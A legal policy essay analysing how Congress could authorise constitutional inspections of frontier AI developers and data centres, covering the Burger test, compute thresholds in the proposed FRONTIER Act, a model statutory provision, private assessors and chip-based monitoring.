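Congress has not written inspection rules for AI developers or the data centres they use. If it did, and the courts accepted that both industries were closely regulated, the law would still have to meet the *Burger* test. The government should have little trouble showing a substantial interest in preventing the theft or misuse of a dangerous model, provided Congress gathers evidence about the companies it wants to inspect. Meeting the rest of the test depends on how the law is drafted. It must state why inspections need to happen without a warrant, and it must limit inspectors about as well as a warrant would.

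### How existing laws treat chemical plants, laboratories and reactors

Existing laws already let the government inspect private sites that hold dangerous chemicals, germs and nuclear fuel. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from the legal research institute LawAI, ranks the use of these laws on AI companies among the less promising options. It concludes that full oversight would almost certainly need new legislation. The older laws are more useful as models for drafting, because they differ widely in how they treat owners who don't want to be inspected.

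The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 lets international inspectors, accompanied by American officials, visit private chemical plants. The government must first ask for consent from the owner, who may refuse for any reason. If the owner refuses, the government needs an administrative warrant for a routine inspection. For a challenge inspection, which takes place because another country suspects cheating, it needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause. The Senate insisted on these rules when it approved the treaty. The Act also keeps inspectors away from financial, pricing, personnel and research data as far as the treaty permits.

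The pathogen rules are much shorter. The statute and regulations allow unannounced inspections but do not set hours or a number of visits.

The Atomic Energy Act lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission provide for inspections of licensed activities, and the Commission has set the details by regulation. For example, staff at a plant with resident inspectors may not tell colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

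| Law | Consent or warrant | Notice of the visit | What inspectors may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Consent first; after a refusal, an administrative or criminal warrant | Written notice to the owner | What the treaty requires, with business and research data mostly excluded |
| Pathogens | Neither | None | Sites and records connected with the regulated work |
| Nuclear power | Neither | None | Records, premises, activities and materials related to the licence |

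The pathogen rules would be the riskiest to copy because they let officials decide which laboratory to visit and how often. The Fifth Circuit found the same fault in the Texas medical laws. The chemical law is the safest, since a judge approves every contested visit. The nuclear rules suit an inspector who works at the site every day, because getting a warrant for each day's inspection would be impractical. Congress would have a better argument for doing without warrants if it wanted officials to work permanently inside AI companies than if it wanted a few visits a year.

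### What inspectors gain from surprise

How much an AI company could hide before an inspection depends on what the inspector wants to see.

An administrative warrant, or even an appointment, would usually be enough for counting chips, because racks of chips are hard to hide. A large training cluster may contain more than 100,000 chips, connected to power, cooling and network cables, and nobody could remove them all overnight. A smuggler could take away a single server in a van, but the gap would still be there when an inspector compared the racks with the register.

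An engineer can delete a month of logs in seconds. An unannounced visit does little to prevent this, because the engineer may work in another city and can act while the inspector is still at reception. Congress could do better by requiring tamper-evident records. Each night, the company would send the regulator a digital fingerprint of that day's log, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the file. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but if anyone later changed an entry, the file would no longer match it. With this protection, the regulator could request the log through a reviewable demand and wait for a judge to settle any dispute.

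Weights raise a different problem, because the company can copy them to a place the inspector doesn't know about. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a connection of ten gigabits a second can transfer in about 27 minutes. An inspector looking for an undeclared copy therefore has a good reason to arrive unannounced.

The strongest argument for surprise inspections concerns everyday security. A developer may have an excellent written security policy while its researchers share passwords, leave doors open or keep model weights on ordinary laptops. If it knew an inspector was coming, it could correct all of this just for the visit, much as a mine operator could conceal a hazard.

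| What the inspector wants to check | How fast the company could hide it | What would usually be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in racks | Days or weeks for a large cluster | An appointment or an administrative warrant |
| Logs and test results | Seconds, unless the records are tamper-evident | A reviewable demand, with a duty to preserve records |
| Undeclared copies of weights | Under an hour | An unannounced visit |
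| Everyday security | Minutes or hours | An unannounced visit |
| A theft in progress | It may be over before officials arrive | Immediate entry under the emergency exception |

Even where surprise matters, a magistrate could issue a warrant without telling the company, so the government would also have to argue that its visits were too frequent for warrants to be practical. That argument is weak for AI. If a dozen developers had five sites each and inspectors visited every site four times a year, they would need 240 warrants annually, far fewer than New York's junkyard police would have needed.

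Necessity is therefore the hardest condition for an AI inspection law to meet. The law could still meet it if the courts deferred to Congress's findings, as the Supreme Court did in *Dewey*. A finding of necessity for AI companies would be more convincing if Congress allowed warrantless visits only for security checks and searches for undeclared copies, and not for billing records, which inspectors do not need to see immediately.

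### Which companies the law should cover

The law would have to make clear to both inspectors and companies which companies may be inspected. The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, shows how difficult this is. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with four other members from both parties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925 and shows that it was referred to the committees on energy and commerce and on science. It was still before the energy and commerce committee in mid-September, when Obernolte told Saxena that he hoped for a hearing in November.

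The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from Rep. Trahan's office, puts the threshold for such a model at 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning and other later training. A "large" frontier developer must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A supporter quoted by Rep. Obernolte's office says that tying coverage to AI spending spares smaller innovators unnecessary red tape.

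The revenue figures are a poor guide to danger. A company that had spent $20 billion on training but had not yet sold anything would be in the lowest tier and would not have to register or hire an outside auditor.

A more serious problem with the computing threshold is that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below it, using less than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the training of the company's models that December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026), quotes the company as saying that many of the 2026 models used "considerably less". The post adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training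 in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks, so the omission of that stage does not explain why the models fall below the threshold.

Anthropic might still be a frontier developer under the bill, because one model above the threshold is enough and a reply to the same post argues that Anthropic's largest models may have exceeded it. But most of the bill's duties apply to particular frontier models. The published safety plan has to cover each frontier model, and a developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights. If someone stole a highly capable Claude model that Anthropic had trained with fewer operations than the threshold, the theft itself would not count as a critical safety incident. A more efficient competitor that never crossed the threshold would have no duties under the bill.

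The regulator could not correct this, because the bill lets it raise the thresholds but not lower them. When it reviews the thresholds every two years, it must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower the thresholds, because they let developers build the same model with less computing power.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has said that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations can miss capable models, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Since June 2026 the company has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. The proposal has some credibility because McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which he believes train less efficiently.

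A lower threshold would cover more models every year as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, warns that a regulator must either cope with many qualifying models or keep raising the threshold. Treaty proposals vary even more widely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found thresholds for regulation as low as 10²¹ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the bill's threshold.

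Other measures have faults too. Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. A lower loss normally indicates a stronger model. But IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) and also a lower score on an index of capabilities (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

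Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend using computing power only to identify models that deserve a closer look, and combining it with other measures over time. This approach suits an inspection law, which Congress could apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, whatever their revenue. The spending test would keep the number of covered companies small. The regulator should be able to raise or lower the computing threshold after public notice, and to exempt a company whose models prove harmless.

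### A model provision

The first clause would tell companies whether the law applies to them:

> No company that meets the thresholds may train or keep a covered model without a developer's licence. No company may run a covered data centre without a provider's licence. Each January the regulator must publish a list of licensed companies and the sites it may inspect.

The published list gives notice, which is one of the two things a substitute for a warrant must provide. It also determines where inspectors may go, so an inspector could not treat a researcher's house as a licensed site just because she sometimes worked there.

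*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) suggests that Microsoft could hold a licence for the data centres where OpenAI trains its models, while OpenAI held one licence to train them and another to release them. Separate licences would help with inspections, because a provider's licence should not let inspectors search its customers' files. The law would also need to set a minimum size for covered data centres, and 10,000 advanced chips would be a sensible starting point. If each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a data centre of that size performs 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days.

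Next, the law has to list what inspectors may examine:

> At a developer's site, an inspector may examine the controls that protect covered weights, the register of stored copies, the log of access to them, and the results of required safety tests. At a data centre, an inspector may examine the chips, the chip register, and the record of each customer's total use.

This clause leaves out employees' messages, unrelated research and customers' files, so officials would need a warrant or a subpoena to get them. Every item on the list should also correspond to a duty elsewhere in the Act, so that inspectors have a definite standard to apply. A rule that two people must approve every copy of the weights provides such a standard, but a general power to examine "security" does not.

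The power to inspect without a warrant should cover only part of the list. Inspectors could arrive unannounced to check security controls, stored copies and the access log. Surprise adds little when checking older test results and total use, so the regulator would demand those in writing, and the company could object before a judge.

The timing clause would borrow from the mining law:

> Inspectors shall make two unannounced visits a year to each listed site, between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. on a working day.

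If the law sets the same fixed number of inspections for every company, each company knows that its competitors are inspected as often as it is, and an official cannot use daily visits as a punishment. Inspections during business hours are enough for most purposes.

The law must then say who chooses the day and what justifies an extra visit:

> The regulator's head office shall choose the inspection dates by lot. It may order a further visit only after a reported incident, a failed inspection, a signed complaint or an unexplained discrepancy in a register. The inspector shall give the company the reason in writing on arrival.

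This clause supplies a rule for choosing which companies to inspect, which the junkyard law lacked. The field inspector has no say in the choice. A company that receives an extra visit can compare the written reason with the four grounds in the Act and challenge the visit if none applies.

Copying needs its own rule because a copy of the weights is the model itself:

> An inspector may copy register entries, access logs and required test results, and may record the digital fingerprint of a file of weights. An inspector may not copy weights, source code or customers' files.

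A fingerprint lets the inspector confirm on a later visit that the company is still storing the model it tested. If the inspector could take the weights away, the government's computers would become another target for thieves. If officials need to test a model directly, staff can run the tests on the company's machines while the inspector watches.

A further clause would protect secrets after the visit:

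> Officials may use inspection records only to enforce this Act, or to refer evidence of a crime found during an inspection that stayed within the Act's limits. The regulator shall keep a log of every search of those records. For two years after leaving office, no inspector may work for a competitor of a company that he or she inspected.

Limits on later use of what inspectors collect help define the scope of a search when information from one visit goes into a permanent database, although the *Burger* test does not expressly require confidentiality. They also reduce the risk of a claim for compensation, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that a trade secret can be property under the Takings Clause. Federal employees already commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets without authority. The employment rule addresses a gap in that protection, since a former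 inspector can use what he remembers without handing over a document.

The last clause deals with refusal:

> If a company refuses entry, the inspector may not use force. The company shall preserve its records and stop moving covered weights while the regulator seeks a warrant or a court order. Penalties begin only if the company breaches the preservation duty or disobeys the judge.

Precompliance review would give companies more protection than *Burger* requires. But a court might decide that AI developers are not closely regulated, and a statute that provided such review would then be much more likely to survive. A clause deeming licensees to have consented to inspection would be a poor alternative, because courts treat such clauses as notice rather than free agreement.

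The drawback is that a dishonest company gains some hours. The preservation duty helps only if the regulator can detect a breach, which is another reason for the nightly fingerprints. Congress could also have a judge on call, so that a refusal in the morning led to a ruling that afternoon. If the company still kept the inspector out, the regulator could suspend its licence.

### What the FRONTIER Act would let officials see

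The FRONTIER Act contains no clause like these. It would give federal officials no power to enter a developer's premises, inspect its computers or issue a subpoena, and it sets no inspection or reporting duties for compute providers. A large developer must register before developing or operating a frontier model, but registration means filing a form and paying a fee. The form lists the company's US offices but not the data centres where it trains models or stores weights.

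Instead, the bill would require every large developer to hire a private outside auditor each year to check whether the developer had followed its own safety plan. The auditor would get access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed. To protect trade secrets or security, the developer could require the auditor to read documents on the premises and could forbid copying or note-taking.

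Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. The assessor would judge whether the plan was good enough, as well as whether the company had followed it. The standard is whether safeguards make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The assessor would report at least every six months, and within seven days if it found that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer held. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend work on the model or its use.

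On request, the assessor and the developer must give the under secretary and the Attorney General the unredacted assessment and its supporting materials. A developer that refuses would not face the daily fine of up to $1 million, because the bill leaves this duty out of its list of punishable violations. The Attorney General would have to ask a court for an injunction, which gives the developer something close to precompliance review, whether or not the drafters intended it.

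An obvious weakness of this arrangement is that if the assessor overlooks a problem, no government official can inspect the company. The under secretary can order an extra assessment to check earlier findings, to see whether the company has corrected a fault, or to follow a significant change in risk, but a private assessor, possibly the same one, would carry it out. Fathom (2026), a non-profit organisation that developed the idea of independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. A narrow inspection power would be one such way, though Fathom did not propose it.

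### Whether a private assessor's visit is a government search

Inspections by private assessors could still be subject to the Fourth Amendment. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that required private railroads to test workers' blood and urine after serious accidents and allowed them to run other tests. The Court treated both kinds of test as government searches, the required ones because the railroads had no choice and the optional ones because the government encouraged them and had a right to receive the results. It then upheld the tests as reasonable.

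An IVO's visit looks much like the compulsory tests. Federal law would require the developer to hire an assessor and let it in, and the assessor would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time. In the Sixth and Eighth Circuits, that compulsion alone may be enough to make the assessor a government agent. The argument for treating it as one is strongest when the under secretary orders an extra assessment, because an official has then decided that a particular company should be inspected.

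The government could answer that the developer chooses the assessor, pays it and may impose security rules. Public companies must also hire outside accountants, and lawyers do not usually consider those audits government searches. The comparison is fair for a routine assessment under a contract the developer has negotiated, but less convincing once officials can order the visit and collect the working papers. A court would probably treat at least the ordered assessments as searches.

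The inspections would then have to be reasonable. The U.S. House of Representatives bill limits the selection of targets well, since an assessor works for one developer and cannot choose among companies. It limits scope less tightly, because an assessor may see "all other information reasonably necessary" for its work, and the bill does not list places or set hours. The sponsors' summary describes access "at any time", which suggests surprise visits, but a court would follow the bill, which provides for "timely access upon request".

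The penalty for refusing an assessor is a greater risk. It can reach $1 million a day, so a developer that disputed a request for 30 days might owe $30 million. The Attorney General must sue to collect, so a judge would hear the developer's objection before it paid, but the penalties would have accumulated by then. AI developers are not closely regulated now, so under *Patel* they are entitled to contest a search without that threat. Congress could solve this with one sentence letting a developer take a disputed request to a judge and stopping the daily penalty until the judge rules.

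Voluntary access raises none of these difficulties. According to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic plans to place outside evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment staff. If the company invites them freely, its consent is enough to allow inspection of its own premises and records. But a company can withdraw its invitation, and is most likely to do so when the evaluators find something embarrassing.

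### Monitoring from inside the chip

Some visits might become unnecessary if chips reported what inspectors want to know. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several designs. A chip could verifiably report how much computing it had done. Encrypted connections between chips could show which of them were working together on one training run. A location check could help an owner prove that nobody had diverted its chips to a forbidden buyer. Offline licensing would let a chip work only while it held a valid digital licence.

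Monitoring of this kind would satisfy parts of the *Burger* test fairly well. Every chip would report on the same schedule, so officials could not single out one company. The designers can also fix the scope in advance, for instance by having each chip report a monthly total and nothing about the code or data. High-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023, according to figures that O'Gara and colleagues cite, so a rule limited to them would affect almost no other computing.

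Requiring a device that reports to the government may be a search, and the owner could not refuse individual readings. The ruling on Maine's lobster boats would help the government only if the chips' owners were closely regulated. Congress would take less legal risk by requiring a meter that stored its totals inside the data centre until an inspector asked for them, as a truck's electronic log does. Offline licensing goes further than a search because a chip that stops working when its licence expires can shut down a business. The owner should therefore have a hearing before the regulator withholds renewal, except in an emergency.

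The technology is also unfinished. O'Gara and colleagues list tampering by skilled attackers, possibly including governments, and the leakage of trade secrets as open problems. New features take years to reach the market, and the chips already in data centres would not have them. Inspectors would still need to visit occasionally to check that the meters were genuine and that nobody had bypassed them.

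Even a perfect meter could replace only some inspections. It could make most visits to count chips unnecessary, and those visits had the weakest need for surprise. But it could not show whether a researcher had left weights on a laptop or a developer had ignored a bad test result. Kaplan's figures suggest it would be even less useful. If developers can train leading models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a meter set to report only larger runs will miss those training runs. A meter set much lower will report many harmless projects, and officials will have to ask those companies what they were doing.
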